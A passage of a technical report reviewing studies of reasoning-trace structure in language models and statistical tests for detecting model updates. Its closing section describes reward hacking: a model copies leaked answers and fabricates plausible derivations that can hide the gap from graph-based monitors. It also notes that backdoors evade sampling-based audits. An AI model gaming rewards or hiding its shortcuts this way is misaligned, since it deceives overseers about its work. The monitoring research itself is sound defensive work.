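RL and SFT changed some measures in the same direction. The researchers counted patterns of four connected nodes and found that both kinds of training raised the share of patterns with loops. All the trained models ended up with similar proportions, so these patterns can't be used to tell which kind of training a model had.

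The researchers interpret the loops as backtracking and verification. But they counted loops in graphs that combine many traces, so a loop need not occur in any single trace. If one trace goes from A to B to C and another goes straight from A to C, the combined graph contains a triangle, although neither trace returned to an earlier step. The edges also record only the order of steps, so even a real return wouldn't show that the model used its earlier work.

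### Loops within a single trace

In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The paper calls the distilled versions "large reasoning models", but they were trained by SFT, so this is a study of SFT. The researchers sorted each model's hidden states into 200 clusters, then drew a separate graph for each trace by joining the clusters in the order they appeared in the trace. A loop in one of these graphs therefore means that the model returned to an earlier kind of step.

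The distilled 32-billion-parameter model had about five cycles per trace, counted as the number of times it came back to its most revisited cluster. Its graphs also had larger diameters. The diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between nodes, where the length of each edge is the distance between the centres of the two clusters. A third measure, the small-world index, was about six times the base model's:

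S = (C / C_random) ÷ (L / L_random)

C measures how often a node's neighbours are joined to each other, and L is the average path length. The denominators are the values expected in a random graph of the same size and average number of connections per node. A high S means the graph has tight local groups without correspondingly long paths between them.

The study reports no control for trace length, but longer traces are more likely to contain cycles by chance, so a model that only wrote more would appear to reflect more. If a model moved at random among 200 clusters, never staying in the same one for two steps in a row, a 10-step trace would revisit a cluster about 17% of the time and a 40-step trace about 98% of the time.

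Diameter has a different weakness. Each model's distances come from its own hidden states, so training that spread those states further apart would enlarge the diameter even if the model visited the same steps in the same order. Matsutani's group avoided this by embedding every model's sentences with one shared model.

More cycles don't always mean more careful reasoning. On the hardest problem set, every trace from the distilled 14-billion-parameter model contained a cycle, a higher rate than for the more accurate 32-billion-parameter model. Minegishi and colleagues found that the smaller model switched between languages and repeated itself, which probably explains some of its cycles.

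Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to the engineers' situation, because it began with a model that already followed instructions and used only 1,000 training examples. Diameters tended to grow during training. They were also larger with an improved version of the dataset, which raised accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. A small amount of training can therefore change a structural statistic, though longer traces might again explain part of the change.

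### What a student takes from its teacher

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest controlled evidence that training data affect the structure of reasoning, in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They collected about 500,000 mathematics problems, had two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, write a trace for each, and kept only the traces with correct answers. They then trained four base models on each teacher's traces, using the same settings. Differences between two students trained from the same base model therefore can't come from the problems or the correctness of the answers.

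To compare the teachers' habits, they took 100 traces from each, on the same problems, and had a language model label every step as "Propose" (trying a new idea), "Deduce" (carrying the current one forward), "Verify" or "Backtrack". The labels matched human judgement on 92.5% of 200 steps.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per trace | 260 | 113 |
| Share of Propose steps | 33.3% | 22.5% |
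| Share of Deduce steps | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Probability that Propose follows Propose | 0.53 | 0.34 |

DeepSeek-R1 was much more likely than gpt-oss-120b to follow one new idea (a Propose step) with another before working either out, but much of that gap arises because DeepSeek-R1 proposes ideas more often. If steps came in random order, the probability that one Propose step follows another would roughly equal the overall share of Propose steps. The observed probability is 1.6 times that share for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 times for gpt-oss-120b, so counting Propose steps would have revealed most of the difference that the transition matrix shows here.

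The students differed in the same way as their teachers. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the Qwen3-8B student of DeepSeek-R1 had a 12% higher probability than the student of gpt-oss-120b of following one proposal with another. This gap is smaller than the one between the teachers, whether 12% means percentage points or a relative increase. Results were similar with Llama 3.1 8B. The engineers can therefore expect a student to show its teacher's habits in a weaker form, at least on problems outside its training set.

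This might not show up on an ordinary benchmark. The two Qwen2.5-7B students both scored 95.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The difference was obvious on harder sets. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the students of gpt-oss-120b scored 4.8 to 21.0 percentage points higher, depending on the base model.

Li, Xi and colleagues then deleted a random 10% of the steps from every training trace and trained new students. Accuracy fell more for students of gpt-oss-120b, while students of DeepSeek-R1 lost little and sometimes improved. The same contrast appeared when they deleted 20% or 30%. This suggests that later steps in the gpt-oss-120b traces relied more on earlier ones, so deletions broke more of the reasoning. This evidence is indirect because the experiment measures what a student learns from a damaged trace and doesn't identify which steps depended on which.

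The study has two important limitations for detecting changes. The traces differed greatly in length, and the researchers report no repeat training runs with different random seeds. Without repeats, engineers can't tell how much two students of the same teacher would differ by chance.

#### Profiles of effort

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) covers more models but has less control over how they were trained. The researchers used GPT-5 to sort 410,991 sentences, written by 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems, into eight categories: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor and answer. Most of the categories come from a theory that the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld developed by watching people solve problems. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on about 86% of a test sample.

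Reasoning models used between 9% and 14% of their tokens for exploring, compared with less than 3% in ordinary instruction-following models. They also verified more. Short loops, such as exploring, pausing to assess progress, and then exploring again, best distinguished the two groups.

How a model divides its tokens among the categories is good evidence that it has had some kind of reasoning training, but little evidence of which teacher it had. The study concludes that distillation preserves the teacher's profile, because the profiles of DeepSeek-R1's students are similar to its own. But in the study's data, two reasoning models that are not among the distilled models are even closer to DeepSeek-R1. Between 6.2% and 7.2% of a student's tokens would have to change category to match DeepSeek-R1's profile, depending on the student, compared with 5.0% for Phi-4-Reasoning and 5.8% for Qwen3-32B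 in reasoning mode.

Changing the problems can affect a model's reasoning more than changing the model. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode used 10.5% of its tokens to check its work on the olympiad problems and 55.9% on grade-school ones, a fivefold difference with no training. A comparison between two versions of a model is therefore only meaningful if both answer the same problems.

### Changes in the hidden states

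With access to the weights, an investigator can look for a change in the hidden states as well as in the text. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden state at the end of each sentence and compressed it to fewer dimensions. They fitted a statistical model that switches among a few latent states. Each latent state has its own rule for predicting the next sentence's compressed hidden state, and a transition matrix gives the probabilities of switching between latent states. They compared four base models with their reasoning counterparts, three of which were distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

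On average, three of the study's four statistics moved the same way in every pair. Of these three, the most consistent sign of a change, according to the study, was how far the rows of the transition matrix lie from uniform switching, in which every latent state is equally likely to come next. This distance averaged between 0.39 and 0.55 for the base models and between 0.58 and 0.61 for the reasoning models.

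This statistic turns out to add little to two simpler ones. Suppose a model has K latent states, stays in its current one with probability p, and makes no other move with a probability above 1/K. Its distance from uniform switching is then exactly

p − 1/K

This formula reproduces all eight published averages to within 0.02 when given the study's average values for p and the effective number of states. The uniform result therefore comes from different changes in different model pairs. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen pair, p rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, while the effective number of states rose from 2.6 to 5.3. In the Llama pair, the effective number of states stayed near 4.6, while p rose from 0.70 to 0.82. An auditor would learn more by reporting p and the effective number of states separately.

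Length could also affect K, the number of latent states. The researchers chose K with a criterion that accepts an extra state only if the data support it, and longer traces supply more data. The differences remained when the researchers used only problems that both models solved. When they shuffled the sentences, the latent states became much less persistent and the statistical model predicted worse than a simpler one without switching, so the latent states depend on the order of the reasoning. But none of the checks in the main text hold length fixed.

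Harrasse and colleagues suggest that RL might produce long-lasting latent states because it rewards whole solutions, which could favour sticking to one strategy. Most of their reasoning models learned by imitation, so these comparisons can't show whether RL has that effect.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, found much less change. They gave mathematics problems to three versions of Llama 3.1 8B (base, instruction-tuned and distilled from DeepSeek-R1) and asked for numbered steps. They trained linear classifiers to predict the number of the next step from the hidden state just before it. The classifiers worked well even on the base model, and a classifier trained on one version usually scored above 0.90 on the others. Distillation mainly made the hidden state just before the final answer recognisable in earlier layers.

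The two studies are compatible, because models can track their progress in the same way but move between kinds of reasoning differently. The choice of measurement still matters, because an auditor who relied on the step-number classifiers might have concluded that a base model and a reasoning model were organised in nearly the same way.

### How RL changes length

Training often changes the length of traces as well as their structure, and RL can make them longer or shorter. Rewarding correct answers can lengthen traces if extra checking earns more reward. Length penalties and tight length limits favor shorter traces. The formula that turns rewards into updates also affects length, even when the problems and the reward stay the same.

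In a widely used method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If Aᵢ is answer i's score relative to the group and nᵢ is its length in tokens, the original method gives each token in that answer a weight of

Aᵢ / nᵢ

When the penalty for a wrong answer is divided by the answer's length, each token in a 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in an equally bad 1,000-token answer, so the model can drift towards longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, the same division gives each token of a shorter answer more reward.

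The variant Dr. GRPO removes the division, and Matsutani and colleagues describe it as more efficient with tokens. Their two smaller RL models used this variant, while the largest used GRPO. A supplier could change the length of its model's traces by switching between the two, without new data or a change in what it rewards.

The Schoenfeld-based study shows how deliberately shortening traces can change their structure. It compares a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with three more efficient models. Two of these, L1 and ThinkPrune, were trained with RL to control or shorten their reasoning, and the third comes from Arora and Zanette.

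| | Average tokens | Analysing | Exploring | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 9,897 | 26.9% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| Arora and Zanette | 5,312 | 28.3% | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 20.8% | 10.7% | 8.4% |
| L1 | 2,437 | 18.3% | 15.1% | 7.0% |

The share of verification falls steadily as the traces get shorter, so length alone might account for it. Exploration, however, drops most in the model whose traces shortened least and rises in the model whose traces shortened most. This hints that the training methods change structure in different ways, but the evidence is weak because there is only one model per method.

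Li, Fan and colleagues also found that loops between analysis and verification were much rarer in L1. They scored each loop by whether it appeared at all in a trace, so a short trace is less likely to count as having a loop even if the model loops just as often per sentence. For example, if a loop occurs at random and averages four occurrences per long trace, about 98% of long traces will contain it. In traces a quarter as long, it would occur once on average, and only about 63% would contain it.

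None of these comparisons matches traces by length before measuring structure, so they don't show how much structure would change if length stayed fixed. The two-teacher experiment provides the best partial evidence. Removing the 20% of DeepSeek-R1 traces with the highest share of branching words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", raised the students' average accuracy by 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points. Removing the longest 20% lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points, and the two sets of traces overlapped little. Branching and length are therefore separate properties that affect students differently. But the experiment doesn't show whether the two teachers would still branch at different rates in traces of equal length.

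The engineers could check this in their own data by comparing old and new traces of similar length on the same problem. This control is imperfect because, if the update made the model terser, its remaining long traces may come from attempts that went badly, which could give them an unusual structure. The engineers could also cut every trace off after the same number of steps, but verification becomes more common towards the end of a trace, so the cut would remove more verification from whichever model writes longer traces. A shift would be more convincing if it appeared under both methods.

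### Expected shifts

The ratings below are judgements about how well the evidence supports each direction of change. Even for the best-supported shifts, the evidence comes mainly from mathematics, and none of the shifts has an established false-alarm rate.

| Kind of training | Statistic | Direction of shift | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on a base model | decay rate β of visits, degree and betweenness | up, about 2.5 times | moderate: holds for mathematics and code, but with unmatched training data |
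| SFT on another model's traces | the same decay rates | down, to about a third | moderate for the direction, weak for the size, because traces also got longer |
| RL | number of distinct correct solutions | usually down | moderate: a Llama model went the other way |
| RL or SFT | four-node patterns with loops | up | moderate for the direction, but no help in telling RL from SFT |
| SFT on traces that branch often | chance that one proposal follows another | up, compared with SFT on traces that branch less | strongest: same problems and starting models, but unmatched length |
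| Distillation | cycles, diameter and small-world index | up | weak to moderate: seen on several problem sets, but without a length control |
| Reasoning training in general | share of tokens spent exploring and verifying | up | moderate, but little help in identifying the teacher |
| Distillation | persistence and number of latent states | number up, though sometimes barely; persistence mixed | weak to moderate: the mix varies by model, and length may contribute |
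| RL that shortens traces | share of tokens spent verifying | down | weak: one model per method, and length alone might explain it |

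## Choosing the statistics and testing for a change

The shifts in the previous table suggest where the engineers should look. To test for a change with a known false-alarm rate, they have to settle the details of the test before they look at the new model's traces, and then follow a fixed procedure:

1. Choose a set of problems, and give both versions the same prompts with the same settings.
2. Collect traces from both versions on every prompt, alternating between the versions.
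3. Hide which version wrote each trace, and build all the graphs with one frozen annotator.
4. Compute a short list of statistics written down in advance.
5. On each prompt, subtract the old version's average from the new version's, then average these differences over the prompts.
6. Work out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.
7. Report the size of the difference and its uncertainty, whether or not the test raises an alarm.

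The engineers should first run the whole procedure on two batches of traces from the old version, where the true difference is zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran this check on answers instead of graphs. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured whether their answers to unrelated questions became more self-interested. Comparing two samples from the same configuration, for each of 40 model configurations, produced two false alarms, as expected at a 5% false-alarm rate. The unmodified model's scores also varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. Alternating between the old and new versions on the same servers keeps such variation out of the comparison.

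Kaplan's study also shows why the engineers should list their statistics before the test. A preliminary run covered seven traits, and self-interest had one of the clearest shifts, at about 18 percentage points. Kaplan then wrote new questions about self-interest, and the estimate fell to 12 points. Researchers who pick the statistic that moved most will often pick one that chance exaggerated, so they need fresh data to measure it. The engineers could explore on half of their prompts and save the other half for the test.

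### Five statistics

In the table, n is the number of steps in a trace and E is the number of premise edges between steps. An edge from step i to step j has a span of j − i. The example values come from the pens trace.

| Statistic | Formula | Pens trace | Likely effect of a longer trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition probability | moves from kind a to kind b ÷ all moves out of kind a | 1 for planning to reasoning | changes if habits differ between early and late steps |
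| Incoming edges per step | E ÷ n | 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17 | up, because later steps have more earlier ones to draw on |
| Mean edge span | sum of (j − i) ÷ E | 10 ÷ 7 = 1.43 | up, because longer spans become possible |
| Share of steps with a path to the answer | earlier steps that lead to the answer ÷ (n − 1) | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 | down, if the extra steps are dead ends or late checks |
| Concentration of centrality | 1 − H ÷ log n | 0.03 | small, because log n corrects for size |

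A transition probability is an average over the whole trace. *LUCID* (2026), which estimates transitions between sound steps, defines it that way because pairs of steps at different positions may follow different distributions. For example, a model might check 20% of its calculations in the first 50 steps and 60% of them after that. If its calculations are spread evenly through the trace, it checks 40% of them in a 100-step trace and 47% in a 150-step trace, although its habits at each position are the same.

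Incoming edges per step is a better measure than density, the share of all possible edges that are present. If every step has about two premises, density falls from roughly 8% in a 50-step trace to 2% in a 200-step trace. Mean edge span needs even more care because it can grow with trace length. If edges joined random pairs of steps in a trace of n steps, the average span would be (n + 1) ÷ 3, or about 17 steps in the 50-step trace and 67 in the 200-step trace.

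The share of steps with a path to the answer is 100% in the 66666 trace that derives 19 and 0% in the one that only states it. The measure is fragile, because one edge that the annotator misses can disconnect every step behind it from the answer. Trace length also affects the share. In the logic-puzzle traces of *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, the ratio of verification to the work behind the solution grew with the number of tokens. Checks that come after the solution lower the share because they don't lead to it.

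Concentration of centrality measures whether the reasoning runs through a few important steps. The version here simplifies a score from the same puzzle study. One unit of "flow" starts on the steps that have no incoming edges, divided equally among them. Each step then passes its flow on, in equal parts, along its outgoing edges. If qᵥ is step v's share of all the flow that passes through the steps, then

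H = −Σ qᵥ log qᵥ

When every step carries the same amount of flow, H reaches its maximum of log n and the concentration is zero. In the pens trace, steps 1, 2, 3 and 6 each have 20% of the flow, so the concentration is only 0.03. A ten-step trace in which nine separate observations feed one conclusion has a concentration of 0.22. The study's own score also uses the smallest set of claims that would solve the puzzle, and this set is rarely known for ordinary problems. That score had no significant correlation with token count.

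### Adjusting for length and correctness

A change in trace length can produce a false signal in several of these statistics. When Sun and colleagues compared Llama versions, traces on grade-school mathematics averaged 4.5 steps for the instruction-tuned model and 6.9 for the distilled one. If edges connected random steps, that difference alone would raise the mean span by 44%.

Accuracy can have the same effect. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) drew graphs for ten reasoning models and measured the share of steps in failed branches. This share predicted correctness better than length did. A model that solves more problems will therefore tend to have a smaller share of its steps in failed branches. Suppose that in both versions of a model, 80% of steps lead to the answer in correct traces and 50% in incorrect ones. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the overall average rises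 from 68% to 74%, even though the average within each group is unchanged.

A regression can adjust for both:

statistic = prompt effect + b × version + c × log(length) + d × correct + error

Version is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, so b estimates the difference between versions for traces of the same length and correctness on the same prompt. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses a similar regression to compare correct and incorrect traces. On one set of puzzles, correct traces contained 0.435 fewer hedging phrases per 1,000 characters than incorrect ones after the adjustment.

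The engineers should report b both with and without the adjustment, because the training they want to detect also affects length and correctness. If an update taught the model to skip its checks, its traces would be shorter, and adjusting for length would remove part of the real change. But a difference that appears only without the adjustment could be a change in length alone, which the engineers could have found by counting words.

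Simple graph counts may add little information beyond length. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, a regression on the numbers of nodes and edges, density and degree (edges per node) predicted correctness less well than length alone. A neural network that used the whole graph outperformed length by 3.4 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Predicting correctness differs from detecting a change in training, but the result is a reason to include length as a sixth statistic and to check whether the other five improve on it.

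### Comparing the two sets of traces

For a single statistic, the simplest comparison uses the differences from step 5 of the procedure. If dᵢ is the difference on prompt i and there are N prompts, the estimated change and its standard error are

D = average of dᵢ

SE = standard deviation of dᵢ ÷ √N

An approximate 95% interval is D ± 1.96 SE. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison for benchmark scores because differences in difficulty that affect both models largely cancel out.

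#### The permutation test

A permutation test needs fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. For each prompt, the engineers pool the traces from both versions, randomly split them into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute D. They repeat this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, counting the original grouping as one of the shuffles. If the two versions behave identically, the version labels are arbitrary, and a p-value below 0.05 occurs at most 5% of the time.

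The engineers must shuffle whole traces, because steps in the same trace are related. They should also shuffle traces only with others from the same prompt. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that trace length varies so much between problems that this variation can obscure how length relates to the number of interim guesses in a trace. Shuffling across prompts would add that variation to the noise and could hide a small change.

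This test checks whether the versions behave differently on the chosen prompts. An update that affected only the geometry problems could produce a very small p-value without affecting most of the model's work. To estimate the average change over similar problems, the engineers should resample the prompts themselves. They draw N prompts at random with replacement, keep all the traces for each, recompute D, and repeat. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% interval for D. Kaplan used 10,000 such resamples and always kept the six paraphrases of a question together.

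#### Whole rows of a transition matrix

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares complete distributions, such as everything that can follow a calculation. If p and q are the two versions' probabilities and m is their average, then

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier, here with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. To compare whole matrices, the engineers can average the row divergences, giving more weight to the kinds of step that occur more often.

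Small divergences can matter. If the probability that a check follows a calculation rises from 0.40 to 0.46 and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the divergence is only 0.0027. But sampling noise produces a positive divergence even when the model hasn't changed. With eight kinds of step and 100 independent transitions in each sample, two samples from the same model would have an average divergence of about 0.025, nearly ten times as much. The engineers therefore need to compare the observed divergence with the values from shuffled labels.

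Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is easier to interpret. In this example it is 0.06, the amount of probability that moved. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports both measures, along with a permutation test using 20,000 shuffles, for models that answered questions alone and then in a group.

#### Kernel tests

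Two versions can have the same averages and still behave differently. Suppose the old version makes about ten checks in every trace, while the new one makes none in half of its traces and twenty in the rest. A kernel two-sample test can detect this. A kernel is a function k that scores how similar two traces are, perhaps from their values on the five statistics. The test compares similarity within each version with similarity between versions:

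MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar traces are across versions with how similar they are within each version. If the versions are the same, these similarities are about equal and the MMD is close to zero. Shuffling the labels again provides the p-value. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a kernel test as a baseline for its own method, built for paid model services.

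A broad test can miss a narrow change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits did not change, although two of them shifted clearly. A kernel test also does not directly show what changed. It works best as a backup to a few specific statistics.

### A published example from plain text

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, tested whether simple features of ordinary text reveal a change of model. They had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, 22,000 texts per model. For each text, they computed features such as word count, sentiment, vocabulary diversity and the use of long words. They then compared two models' values for a feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

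D_KS = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of texts with a value of x or less. The researchers first split each model's texts in half and compared the halves on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to another language model. None of these five comparisons falsely showed a difference, and every comparison between successive models showed one.

They also measured sensitivity by mixing texts from two models, text-davinci-003 and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so that two collections differed in only a small share of their texts. The table gives the percentage of these pairs for which the test detected a difference.

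| Feature | Texts per collection | 4% differ | 3% differ | 2% differ | 1% differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 11,000 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Word count | 22,000 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 22,000 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| All features, corrected for multiple tests | 11,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All features, corrected for multiple tests | 22,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Word count was the most sensitive feature, ahead of more elaborate features and two machine-learned summaries of the text. A graph-based test would need to outperform word count to justify its cost. At $2 a trace, annotating 11,000 traces from each of the two versions would cost $44,000, while counting their words would cost almost nothing.

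Word count may have looked unusually good with these models because the newer one wrote much longer texts. The 22,000 texts per model came from only 44 prompts, so the results are precise for those prompts but weaker evidence about others.

Dima's group also gave Llama 3 70B an extra instruction that described it as either the "darkest and saddest" or the "brightest and happiest" model ever, and told it to ignore that instruction. With 3,000 book reviews per condition, the test detected both instructions. Average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad instruction and to 0.48 with the happy one. The experiment involved no training, and even the happy instruction made the reviews gloomier, so the direction of a reliably detected change may not reveal its cause.

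### How many traces to collect

Suppose the engineers want to detect a rise from 0.40 to 0.46 in the probability that a check follows a calculation. They accept a 5% false-alarm rate and want 80% power, meaning that the test should detect a real change of this size 80% of the time. If transitions were independent, the number needed from each model would be

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.46 × 0.54) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 1,065

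With 60 relevant transitions in each trace, 18 traces per model would seem to be enough. But transitions in the same trace tend to be alike. If the model doubts its first result, for example, it may check everything that follows. With a correlation of ρ between transitions in the same trace and m transitions per trace, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9

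The engineers now need about 7,350 transitions, or 123 traces per model. If they ignored the correlation, their standard error would be too small by a factor of √6.9, or about 2.6, and a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate would have a rate of about 46%.

The same mistake occurs with ordinary benchmarks. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for the shared passages. One model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons.

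#### Why prompts matter more than steps

If all 123 traces came from one problem, the engineers would learn a lot about that problem and little about the update. They want to know how the model behaves on problems they haven't tried, so their evidence has to come from many prompts. Miller's formula for the number of prompts separates the two sources of noise. With K traces per version on each prompt, it becomes

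N = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (ω² + 2σ² ÷ K) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the change to detect, σ² is the variance between repeated traces on the same prompt, and ω² is the variance of the true change across prompts. In the running example, a single trace's estimate of the probability has a variance of about 0.028. The table assumes that half of this is variation between repeats, so σ² is 0.014, and that ω² is 0.010.

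| Traces per version on each prompt | Prompts needed | Traces per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 83 |
| 4 | 38 | 152 |
| 10 | 28 | 280 |
| 100 | 23 | 2,300 |

Repeating the same prompts soon stops helping, because repeats can't reduce ω². If every trace takes the same compute, the most efficient design is one trace per version on each of many prompts. It needs fewer than 123 traces because both versions answer the same problems. The engineers still need a few repeats to estimate σ². *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* gives an example of large variation between repeats, in which Qwen3 235B solved the same puzzle correctly twice but one of the graphs was much more diffuse than the other.

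Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

When a test finds no change, the report should still state how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan reports the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a change half that size takes four times as many prompts. Kaplan also reports the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% interval. If that interval runs from −0.01 to +0.03, the engineers can rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points in either direction, but they can't claim that the model is unchanged.

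### False alarms from many statistics

Each extra statistic is another chance for a false alarm. With 20 independent statistics, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A transition matrix for eight kinds of step has 64 entries, so testing each one at the 5% level would almost guarantee at least one false positive. Graph statistics tend to be correlated, which lowers the chance of a false positive somewhat, but it would usually remain far above 5%.

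The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 statistics and a threshold of 0.05, a p-value must be below 0.0025. Holm's method controls the same risk and detects at least as many changes. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Both methods work for correlated statistics. Dima and colleagues also combined p-values with Fisher's method, which requires independent tests and so would be risky for graph statistics.

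The engineers can account for the correlations directly by permuting the labels. In every shuffle, they record the largest standardised difference among all the statistics. They raise an alarm only if the largest difference under the real labels exceeds 95% of those maximums. If two statistics nearly duplicate each other, including both barely raises the threshold for an alarm.

Correcting for multiple tests makes real changes harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction, the number of traces required in the earlier example rises from 123 to 183 for five statistics and 234 for twenty. This is a strong reason to keep the list of statistics short. Testing only the transitions that a suspected kind of training should affect, instead of the whole matrix, also helps.

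### Testing repeatedly

A supplier can change its model at any time, so the engineers may want to test it every week. At the 5% level, 52 independent weekly tests of an unchanged model have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 52 would keep that chance below 5% for the year, but the engineers would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and each test would be less likely to detect a real change. Adding new data to the old and retesting whenever the result looks interesting would also raise the false-alarm rate above 5%.

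Sequential tests allow repeated checks. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built one around an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model has changed. On each prompt, both versions reply, and a scoring program gives the replies scores b and b′ between 0 and 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, tries to give different outputs for the two models' scores. The wealth W then changes as follows:

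new W = old W × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) ÷ e^ε

The tolerance ε is the amount of change the tester is willing to ignore. If ε is zero and the models behave the same, the expected multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every prompt, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. If the models really differed and the network's bets gained 10% on every prompt, the wealth would reach 20 after 32 prompts. In practice some bets lose, so it usually takes longer.

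Richter's group tried this on toxic language. They fine-tuned three open models to undo their safety training and compared ten checkpoints of each with the original. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least changed checkpoints almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The tolerance, ε, is useful to the engineers because they expect some change from an announced update. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. In another, they set it to the difference made by adding worked examples to a translation prompt. The engineers could base it on an earlier update whose training they know about. They would replace the toxicity score with a graph statistic scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which neither experiment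 tried.

Richter and colleagues note that their test isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors. Collecting more samples won't reveal a backdoor if none of the prompts contains its trigger phrase.

#### Continuous monitoring

The gambler can also lose money for months before a change and then need a long time to recover. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by adding a new unit of wealth at every observation:

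new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + λr)

Here r is how much higher the new observation scores than the average of a calibration set from before the change, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor uses earlier observations to learn what to score. A monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so the researchers instead control the average number of observations before that happens. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, the average is guaranteed to be at least about 1,000. For comparison, weekly tests at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about every 20 weeks. The guarantee is exact only as the calibration set becomes very large, but 30 examples were enough in their experiments.

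The researchers tested the method on clinical notes that an AI system drafted for doctors in a rheumatology department in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned what to measure detected the update much faster than monitors with a fixed measure. One version, which used a language model to suggest what had changed, showed that doctors were less often restructuring the drafts or removing unnecessary content after the update. Many of the department's doctors had also noticed that the notes were better organised.

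For reasoning traces, the engineers could draw a few prompts at random from a large fixed pool each day and feed one graph statistic per trace into such a monitor. Using customers' questions would take less compute, but the monitor would also raise an alarm when customers started asking about something else. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers similar protection when testers search for failures and choose each new prompt based on earlier results. Without that protection, engineers who kept adding prompts like the ones that had already shown a difference could not rely on their 5% false-alarm rate.

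## Recognising reward hacking

Suppose the engineers suspect that the update taught the model to copy answers that leak into its prompts. When a model solves a problem, its answer depends on many of its steps because one result feeds the next, whereas a copied answer depends on almost none of them, even if the model writes a page of algebra first. So when a model uses a loophole instead of solving the problem, its answer should depend on fewer steps, and the model should settle on it earlier in the trace.

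A premise graph can show the missing dependence only if the written reasoning has a visible gap, as in the 66666 trace, which states its answer without deriving it. If the model makes up a plausible derivation for the leaked answer, the graph may look normal. Finding out when the model settled on its answer requires an experiment on the model, like those that reveal causal edges. Most of the evidence on reward hacking comes from such experiments, and none of the studies below tested premise graphs on hacked traces.

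### Cutting traces short

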